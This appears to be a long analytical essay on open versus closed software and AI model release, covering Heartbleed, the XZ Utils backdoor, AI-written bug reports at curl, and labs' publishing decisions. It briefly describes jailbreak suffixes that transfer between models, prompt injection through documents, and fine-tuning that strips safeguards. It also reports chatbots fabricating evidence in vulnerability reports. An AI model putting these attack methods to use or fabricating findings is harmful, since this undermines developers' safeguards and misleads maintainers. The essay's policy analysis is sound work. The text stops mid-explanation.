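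The flaws' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With an average lifetime of four years, about a fifth of the surviving flaws would disappear each year, regardless of their age. There was no early burst of fixes, as one might expect under Linus's law if readers cleared out most mistakes soon after release and left a small number of difficult ones. The average age of fixed flaws also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers were working through a backlog of old flaws while adding few new ones, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. The study shows that people can read public code for years without noticing its flaws, but it cannot show whether flaws in closed software last longer, because all 11 projects were open.

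### Heartbleed and the missing readers

The best-known example came in 2014 from OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers used to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, the project accepted code for a "heartbeat", a short message that checks whether another computer is still connected. The sender supplies some text and states its length, and the receiver sends the text back. The new code didn't check that the stated length matched the text. Anybody could send a single letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that letter in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption key. The Morris worm also exploited an unchecked length in 1988, but it overwrote memory instead of reading it.

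A doctoral student wrote the heartbeat code, and one experienced OpenSSL developer reviewed it. Engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the mistake independently, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014, two years after the first release that contained it. Two years was quick for OpenSSL, where the average flaw lasted seven. The project released a fix the same day, but each server's operator had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked. Within days, someone had used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

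OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations at the time and had one person working on it full time. Thousands of companies depended on the library, and each could assume that somebody else was reading the code. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of such flaws, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." By then his foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open projects, had collected several million dollars in pledges from companies including Google and Microsoft for work on OpenSSL and similar software. Openness had let two outside teams find the flaw, but companies agreed to pay for regular review only after it had caused embarrassment.

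### Contributors nobody had met

The flaw in the heartbeat code was accidental. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would catch deliberate flaws. Using invented names, they submitted a few small patches, some of which appeared to fix a minor bug but created a security flaw. They said they had planned to warn the maintainers before anyone merged a faulty patch. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group submitted a batch of useless patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper on the test.

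The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported that maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch in the experiment, which is reassuring, though the number of patches was tiny. Volunteers also rechecked 435 earlier changes by people at the university, which are more informative because they had apparently been sent in good faith. Of these, 39 still needed correcting and later patches had already corrected another 25, so reviewers had let through a mistake in roughly one change in seven. The false names used in the experiment also broke Linux's sign-off rule, but the project learned who was responsible only because the researchers wrote about it.

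A more patient attacker nearly succeeded against XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. One unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021, somebody calling himself Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year, several people unknown to the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in help. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that Jia Tan might soon take a larger role. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases himself.

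In February 2024 he released a version containing a backdoor. He had hidden the harmful code in test files that looked like damaged compressed files, which no reviewer would try to read. The instructions that activated the code were in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public repository, so even someone who read every line there would have missed them. On some systems, the altered library interfered with the remote login program, letting whoever held the right key run any command on the machine.

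Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on an open-source database, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to the backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Having the source code let Freund follow the problem from one program into another, which would have been much harder with closed software. But he was not reviewing XZ Utils when he noticed the delay, and nobody else had noticed the backdoor in the five weeks since its release.

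The XZ Utils attack exploited the parts of open development that depend on trust. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, note that even users of well-reviewed open software have to trust that the published code is complete, that the software it depends on is sound and that nobody has tampered with the tools that build it. They think the "many eyes" argument is much weaker for AI models, partly because reviewers cannot read the weights as they would read code. Weights make up almost all of a model, so an attacker would not need to add an unreadable file to hide something in it, as the XZ Utils attacker did.

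### When AI started reading the code

Until recently, finding a security flaw took a skilled person days or weeks, which is partly why public code never had enough reviewers. AI has removed much of that shortage. The effects are unusually well documented for curl, a program and code library that other software uses to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations.

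From 2019 the curl project paid rewards to people who reported real flaws. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments. Then people hoping for a reward began submitting chatbot output without checking it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash had never happened and the chatbot had made up the technical evidence. The curl team had to read each of these reports before rejecting it. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

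Within weeks the reports had become much better, although curl offered no money for them. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures from Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months.

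A report can be accurate without describing a security flaw. In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, produced 45 findings about curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as security flaws and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg also says that about 43% of all reports earlier in the year turned out to be "just a bug".

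Assessing these reports is now the slow part. Stenberg said in his October talk that it takes hours or days per report, while the repair is usually quick once the team understands the problem. Better reports take longer because the team cannot dismiss them at a glance, and they rarely include a fix. He also cited an estimate by the company Contrast Security for a business application of 1.8 million lines. The AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and having engineers spend half an hour assessing each one cost $128,000.

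So far curl has kept up. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one release in mid-2026 fixed 18 flaws, then a record for the project, and that the oldest dated from March 2001. People had searched for flaws after Mythos, a model Anthropic was giving to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing, found one in May. The October release fixed 22 more, and the team brought it forward by several weeks because one of them was serious (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg calls curl's code some of the most closely examined in the world, yet human readers missed the 2001 flaw for 25 years, and AI tools are now finding the bugs that Raymond expected a crowd of people to find.

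The burden falls on a few people. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours. He points out that no law obliges the project to fix anything, since open-source software comes without guarantees. He feels bound by curl's reputation, and some curl developers also have paying customers whose support contracts include secure releases. Users without such a contract depend on the developers' goodwill for fixes.

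Other projects are under similar strain. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those on projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were poor or AI-generated. Burnout was their main worry, ahead of code quality. The survey groups poor changes with AI-generated ones, although some AI-generated changes may be good, and its figures are respondents' estimates. Three in four maintainers used AI to help vet incoming changes.

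Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes kernel maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Recorded flaws have increased partly because the kernel team took over numbering its own flaws in 2024 and gives a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security. But the number of reports has risen too, and companies that distribute Linux have had to respond. Canonical, which publishes the popular Ubuntu version, has moved to updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

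Faster updates matter because attackers have the same tools. Open-source projects often keep a serious flaw quiet until a fix is ready, then publish both together. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that AI agents can now turn small public clues, such as an unexplained change in a repository, into a working attack before the announcement. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that projects need to repair and release much faster. In Anderson's terms, AI has raised λ for both attackers and defenders. That would not change the balance between them if repairs were immediate, but repairs take time, and an attacker no longer needs much skill to exploit a flaw after the fix is public and before users install it.

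### Whether to close the code

A few developers have responded by withdrawing their code. Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its source in April 2026 but left part of the program open under the name Cal.diy (Mann, *Cal.com*). *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) mentions a growing number of maintainers who still publish their code but no longer accept changes from outsiders. These maintainers lose some of the help that Raymond thought would make bugs shallow.

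Fear of attack is only one possible motive for closing code, and often not the main one. In February the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, suggested hiding their tests so that nobody could use them to have an AI agent rebuild the product. One of them later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. The developer Daniel Saidi began closing some of his projects in October because fewer people were sending him feedback and he disliked supplying free training data to AI companies. In *Closing Up*, Saidi (2026) does not mention security. He has left the old versions online under their old licence but will not update them.

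Stenberg rejects closing the code as a security measure. "Going proprietary is no fix," he said in October. Companies with closed products also had a surge of security fixes in the spring of 2026, when Microsoft fixed a near-record 167 flaws, Oracle at least 450, and Apple at least 52 in an update, up from 20. Stenberg also pointed out that nearly all modern software contains open-source components, which stay public even if a company closes its own code. A project that closes cannot recall the copies people already have, so attackers can keep studying the last public version while friendly outsiders can no longer inspect the new one.

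Anderson's result suggests that public code helps attackers more than defenders when a project has nobody to assess the reports it receives. Such a project could delay attackers for a while by hiding new code, but that advantage will shrink as AI tools get better at analysing compiled programs. Bleasel adds that customers value being able to read and fix the code themselves, and a company loses that appeal if it closes its source.

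By contrast, since 26 October 2026 the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue page. It now keeps only high and critical flaws private until a fix is ready (Stenberg, 2026).

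## AI laboratories between publishing and withholding, 2015–2025

Like the curl team, AI developers have had to choose between publishing and withholding, but their choice concerns entire models. The best known developers have changed their minds. OpenAI promised openness in 2015 and was selling access to closed models by 2020. Meta restricted access to its first Llama model, gave the next ones away, and in 2025 said it would be careful about releasing more. Developers often explained these decisions in terms of safety, but they also had to consider money, staff and competitors.

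### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They feared that a single company, probably Google, would build AI as capable as people and keep it for itself. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

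When OpenAI launched, its founders wrote that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both include this wording. By 17 December a blogger was quoting a version without "safely", and OpenAI's website omits the word today.

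The journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would be helping "Dr. Evil" if he used their work. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, so many AIs in many hands would probably stop the occasional criminal. He thought it much more dangerous for one AI to be vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. The history of open-source software offered much less evidence that a crowd could defend itself against people who used AI to do harm than it did for Raymond's idea that a crowd could find mistakes in a program.

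Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* appeared on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch in 2015. Alexander imagined a careful researcher, Dr. Good, who works out how to build a superhuman AI but wants to test it for years before switching it on. If Dr. Good publishes the designs in the meantime, a careless rival, Dr. Amoral, can download them and skip the testing, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone. Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he didn't think OpenAI's founders had explained why they expected this, and he thought a monopoly on AI would be far less bad than losing control of it.

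A critic sent Alexander's essay to Musk, and Sutskever answered it in an email that UPI (2024) dates to 2 January 2016. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever accepted Alexander's main point that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", to which Musk replied "Yup".

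Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's founders had a safety reason for closing later and a practical reason for staying open in the meantime. OpenAI (2024) released the emails showing this to defend itself after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission, so it had a reason to be selective. It also said that in early 2017 its leaders calculated that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, while the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. A laboratory that needs that much money from investors has a financial reason to stop giving its work away, whatever its views on safety.

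### Bostrom on openness and the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined both Altman's hope and Alexander's fear. He divided the long-term problem in two. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good. He expected openness to do mostly good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. In the long term, he thought publishing code and ideas might prevent a monopoly but would make the control problem harder.

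His main concern was a close race. AI developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms, the first difference disappears and more of them end up near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. With a two-year lead it can wait, but if its rivals are only a month behind, a less careful one will overtake it in that time. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable.

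The risk that at least one rival goes ahead without adequate controls also grows with the number of rivals. If, for illustration, each of n rivals independently has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% with five rivals and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code are likely to build similar systems, which might all have the same flaw. Some technologies may also favour attack so heavily that more defenders do not help. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. Free algorithms would not give everyone equal power either, since people with more computers could do more with them.

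But he thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance, because a team can measure its AI's capabilities but can easily deceive itself about the AI's safety. He therefore favoured openness about risks, safety techniques and a project's goals, none of which necessarily requires publishing the AI itself.

Bostrom saw a difficulty with Sutskever's plan to publish now and stop later, which might seem to offer the benefits of openness without the long-term danger. If a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly on advanced AI was one of the main reasons for openness. Bostrom's analysis is mostly about superintelligent machines, and he called it tentative, but this point applies to any company that gives away one model and might keep the next.

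### GPT-2 in four instalments

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in stages. The company published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Larger models generally wrote more convincingly, so releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI look for problems before it published a more capable version.

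During the nine months, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models for research, either under a legal agreement or through a secure connection. For example, Cornell researchers studied how easily people fell for disinformation written by the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. OpenAI also published samples of GPT-2's writing so that others could train programs to detect text written by the model.

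Others were meanwhile rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy the model was to rebuild. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest model would no longer stop a determined person.

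OpenAI had also found little sign of misuse. Its staff monitored public forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found people discussing GPT-2 but not using it. Those who discussed misuse showed little technical understanding, and such discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. The findings also don't show whether the delay was useful, because misuse would have been just as rare if GPT-2 had never been much help to criminals. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human checking. The delay brought OpenAI publicity but no lasting commercial advantage, since the company eventually gave the model away.

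### Why software's disclosure rules fit AI poorly

OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the delay also used arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it, arguing that attackers could build their own and defenders needed something to study. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, made a similar argument for releasing his company's model. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that disclosure delays in software security often last only about a month.

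In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both sides had assumed too much, because publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers as well as defenders, and the balance differs between fields. Among attackers, publication most helps those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The ideas in a paper help experts, the code helps weaker programmers, and the weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders benefit only if somebody can devise a good defence and get others to adopt it.

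| Question | Typical software flaw | AI that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, since many people can find flaws | Some governments would, but most criminals would not |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, within weeks, that removes the flaw | Often only partial, such as a detector |
| Can the defence spread? | Yes, through software updates | Slowly, since people and institutions must change their habits |
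| Do defenders need the publication? | Yes, to learn which line is wrong | Less so, since large technology companies could often work it out themselves |

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the difficulty of spreading a defence with a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. In an older example, from 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He was following the customs of computer security, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A design for a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, because it helps people build a bomb but not a better shelter.

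Zellers and others hoped that publishing models would help people build detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe thought detectors might help in some cases, but attackers can use them too. When the Grover team kept only the model's articles that passed a detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many such articles. Even a detector that recognised every artificial voice would protect telephone users only if somebody monitored their calls.

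Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, all of them publish. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is reasonable for a profession with shared rules but much less helpful to a company whose rivals have already published.

They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They had no measurements to support this, and they deliberately left out other benefits of publication, including scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. They were also too optimistic about software, since people often leave published flaws unpatched for a long time, as Anderson had noted. Still, a server's owner can install a patch once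 it exists, while no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

### Paid access and leaked weights

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Instead, from June 2020, it sold access through an online service. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, the model was too big for most people to run, and a service made it easier to respond to misuse. The commercial and safety motives are hard to separate, because the same accounts let OpenAI charge customers and cut off anyone who misused the model.

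When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

Other developers published their models. In July 2022 an international collaboration of researchers released the language model BLOOM. In August the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said he trusted the public more than an unelected central authority. Stability had planned to run the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Stability had added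 a filter to block unsafe images, but it checked finished pictures and was not part of the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with a copy of the model could switch the filter off by deleting one line of code.

In February 2023 Meta published the code that ran its first Llama model but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Within weeks programmers had a small version running on laptops, and a team at Stanford had turned a small version into an assistant for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not retrieve them all. In July it released Llama 2 openly, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially for free.

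Seger and colleagues warned that leaks would be frequent, since the weights of most models fit in a file small enough to share untraceably. Opponents of secrecy argued from the same fact that withholding was futile. Neither view has been quite right. Meta had given its weights to many people outside the company, any of whom could have copied them. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own and Microsoft's computers, and no comparable leak came to light in the years that followed. Sharing weights with a large group of approved researchers, which was meant as a compromise between publishing and withholding, seems to be the risky arrangement.

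### Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and rivalled the best closed models on many tests. Zuckerberg began an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the history of Linux. Early on, he wrote, large technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, and few people expected an open project to produce anything as advanced. Developers adopted Linux because it was cheap and they could modify it, and over time it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop the same way.

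Linux overtook Unix, as Zuckerberg said, but through a process that Llama did not have. Outsiders could contribute to Linux itself, but they could only fine-tune their own copies of Llama, while Meta alone trained each new version. Most people cannot afford to train such a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2, while running it cost at most a few cents for a 750-word request. They put the cost of the most advanced models at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to reach billions.

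Supporters of open models could fairly answer that users still gain much of what Linux gave them. Llama offered companies the same kind of control that Bob Young had sold to Red Hat's customers. Zuckerberg emphasised that companies could run it on their own machines, keep their data private, and avoid depending on a supplier who might change its prices or rules.

His letter then turned to safety and distinguished accidents from deliberate harm. For accidents, he argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, as had happened with open-source software. Seger and colleagues had disputed this a year earlier. They agreed that outsiders with the weights could help investigate complicated safety problems, but they doubted that anyone could fix those problems as programmers fix software:

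- Nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to be sure where a fault comes from.
- A model may have learned a bias from its training data, and developers may be unable to remove all such bias.
- Models cannot reliably tell ordinary text from hidden instructions, so a web page or document can contain commands that hijack them.
- Since models respond partly at random, a fault may reappear after many successful tests.

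Users may not install even a good correction. A security patch for ordinary software protects the people who install it, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues give the example of an artist who makes nudes with an image generator and doesn't want to install a version that refuses. Someone using the model for fraud has even less reason to install the update.

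In 2023 researchers found that adding some strings of characters to a question made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They generated the strings automatically using the weights of two open models, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of openness, because publishing one model's weights exposed weaknesses in others. Zuckerberg's supporters could say that the closed models already had the flaw and that academics discovered it only because they had open models to study. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on whether developers can fix the flaw, and in 2023 they could block individual strings but had no general fix.

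Seger and colleagues suggested three ways to get outside scrutiny without publishing the weights: giving independently chosen auditors special access, paying the public to report faults, and releasing models in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

Zuckerberg expected governments and large institutions to contain individual criminals who misused AI, because the institutions would run similar models on far more computers. He wrote that Meta's systems already caught abuse on its social networks this way. He did not think secrecy would work against a country such as China, whose spies could steal model weights that fit on a memory stick. He argued that closing American models would therefore deny them to universities, small companies and allies without keeping them from China.

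His argument about criminals is the same as Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, except that he adds a reason why defenders would win, which is that they have more computing power. This is plausible for spam, where the criminal also needs to run a model millions of times. But Seger and colleagues note that somebody attacking a power grid may need to find only one serious flaw, which could take very little computing. The attacker can also fine-tune the model to undo its safeguards or, with more data and skill, to add dangerous abilities. The developer cannot see what the attacker is doing or take the model back.

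Zuckerberg partly anticipated this. He wanted developers to ask whether a model offered more help than a criminal could quickly get from a search engine, a comparison that researchers call marginal risk. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 had probably not reached the most dangerous level, that some later ones would, and that developers should withhold those "at least initially", until society had better defences. One could accept their argument and still think that Meta was right to release Llama 3.1. They and Zuckerberg disagreed mainly about later models and about whether governments should have a say in release decisions.

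Zuckerberg also acknowledged Meta's commercial interests. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor again. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. Meta could also use any tools that other companies built around Llama. Bostrom had described this kind of motive in 2017, noting that a firm may profit from a free idea if it owns something else that the idea makes more valuable. Such a motive suggests that Meta might change its policy when its business changed, though it doesn't make Zuckerberg's safety arguments wrong.

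### Howard on concentrated power

Proposals to keep dangerous models closed leave somebody in charge of them, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, thought this was the greater danger. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and possibly a licence to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

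Howard reasoned that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never be used for harm. He concluded that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But the developer's staff would still have the full version. They could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else would grow. If AI became as powerful as the white paper warned, a few companies could end up more powerful than governments, including those meant to regulate them.

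Howard didn't expect the restrictions to stop dangerous people, since anyone who badly wanted the full model could bribe an employee, steal the weights, get a job at the company, or spend about $100 million on training another. Ordinary people and independent safety researchers would have only the restricted service. Like Altman in 2015, he preferred to rely on the majority, expecting that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that experts everywhere could work on defences.

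He wanted governments to regulate how people used models, not who developed them. Hospitals that used AI in treatment would have to meet safety rules, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He would secure machines that print DNA if they could help someone make a dangerous virus. He admitted this would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers.

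Howard identified a real problem with restriction that its supporters can easily overlook. The auditors and research partners whom Seger and colleagues recommend would usually need a company's permission, unless a law guaranteed their access, and OpenAI's change of course showed how much a company's policy can change. He was less convincing on misuse. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because only using it can, which is true of a model that stays in the laboratory. Once a company publishes the weights, authorities have to deal with users all over the world, including those they cannot find, and the damage may be too great for later punishment to help much. Howard also believed that there was plenty of time to learn, and cited a forecast of less than a 1% chance that AI would transform the world by 2043. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast assumed.

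### DeepSeek, Washington and Meta in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On several mathematics and programming tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining its methods, but not the training data. The licence, less restrictive than Llama's, let anyone use R1 for any purpose. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as expected.

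DeepSeek's R1 seemed to confirm Zuckerberg's prediction that open models would catch up. But DeepSeek had developed R1 privately with its own staff, as Meta had developed Llama, so R1 was not evidence that a community could build a model the way one had built Linux. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If so, part of R1's success depended on closed models.

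DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that publishing attracts talented people. Sutskever made the same point about recruitment in 2016.

The release also produced something like the race that Bostrom had described. Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. R1's open weights also let users modify it. The original model avoided or gave official answers to questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In February the American company Perplexity released a version with this censorship removed by fine-tuning, the same technique that removes a model's safeguards.

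At the end of January Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. A few weeks later Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* raised the question of whether abandoning openness had been unnecessary and had even hurt the company's business, and Altman hinted that open models were coming. In August OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its most capable models closed.

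The US government endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It argued that they let new companies avoid depending on a single supplier, let businesses and public agencies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and make academic research possible. It also wanted American models, not Chinese ones, to become the world's standard. These commercial and foreign policy reasons would apply even if open models were no safer than closed ones. The government promised researchers better access to computing power but left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

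A week later Meta became more cautious. In a public letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people, Zuckerberg wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so releasing them might mainly help Meta's competitors, and that there were safety concerns too. Meta's circumstances had also changed, as the Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring and the company was spending heavily to hire researchers for a new laboratory.

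Mark Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview, three months before his letter about Linux, he said Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. Companies that had built products on Llama could keep the versions they had, but they had no right to the next one. Linus Torvalds could not close off future versions of Linux in the same way, because thousands of contributors still own the copyright in their parts of the code and have licensed them only under the GPL.

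## Attempts to develop AI models collectively, 2021–2026

Users of Meta's Llama models had no say in what Meta would train next. Between 2021 and 2026, several groups tried to give outsiders a larger part in making models. Some wrote tools for patching the weights of trained models, as programmers patch Linux. Others designed and trained new models in public, or connected computers in different countries to train a single model.

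### Whether outsiders can patch or fork a model

Nobel and colleagues doubt that pull requests can work without the training data, and they make a similar case about forks. A fork of Linux includes everything needed to take it in a new direction. Engineers outside Meta could fine-tune Llama 2, but they could not have turned it into Llama 3 because Meta had kept the data. Nobel and colleagues also imagine developers who want to adapt a chat model for medical diagnosis. A different architecture, or arrangement of the calculations that use the weights, might keep better track of a patient's history. But the old weights don't fit a new architecture, and the developers lack the text to train new ones. If they make smaller changes to the old model instead, they will have to redo them each time Meta releases a better one.

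The point about architecture applies to a complete redesign, but smaller changes are possible. In the summer of 2025 Marin, a project that began at Stanford University to train models entirely in public, was partway through training a model with 32 billion weights when its error rate began to jump. The team moved the weights into a slightly different architecture that added a step to keep some intermediate values from growing too large. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the model recovered after training on about 10 billion more tokens. Marin still had its original data, but a team without it might have been able to do the same with similar public text.

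Even with the data, a contributor can't predict what a change will do. The Marin team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to choose the mixture of text for its latest large model, as Held explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026). An outsider who wants to propose a better mixture can download the same datasets but also needs enough computers to test the idea. The improvement reaches users only when somebody trains the model again, which takes far longer and costs far more than recompiling Linux. Nobel and colleagues are right that forks and contributed changes usually need the data, but the cost of computing would still exclude most contributors even if every developer published its data.

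### Patches and merges for weights

Colin Raffel, a computer scientist who helped develop several widely used language models, thinks that better tools could make contributions practical. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (Raffel, 2023), he complains that developers never update a model after release, and people use it until a better one replaces it. If the programming language Python had not changed after its first version, it would lack basic features and thousands of bug fixes that volunteers have since contributed. Raffel wants a community to improve models continually, which would require small patches, a way to merge them, public tests, and version numbers that show how much has changed.

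Ordinary training makes small patches difficult because each step adjusts every weight, so a record of the change is as large as the model. But researchers have found that they can often get a similar result with a much more compact change. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights. Instead of changing these directly, a contributor can leave W alone and train two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the patched version is

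W′ = W + BA

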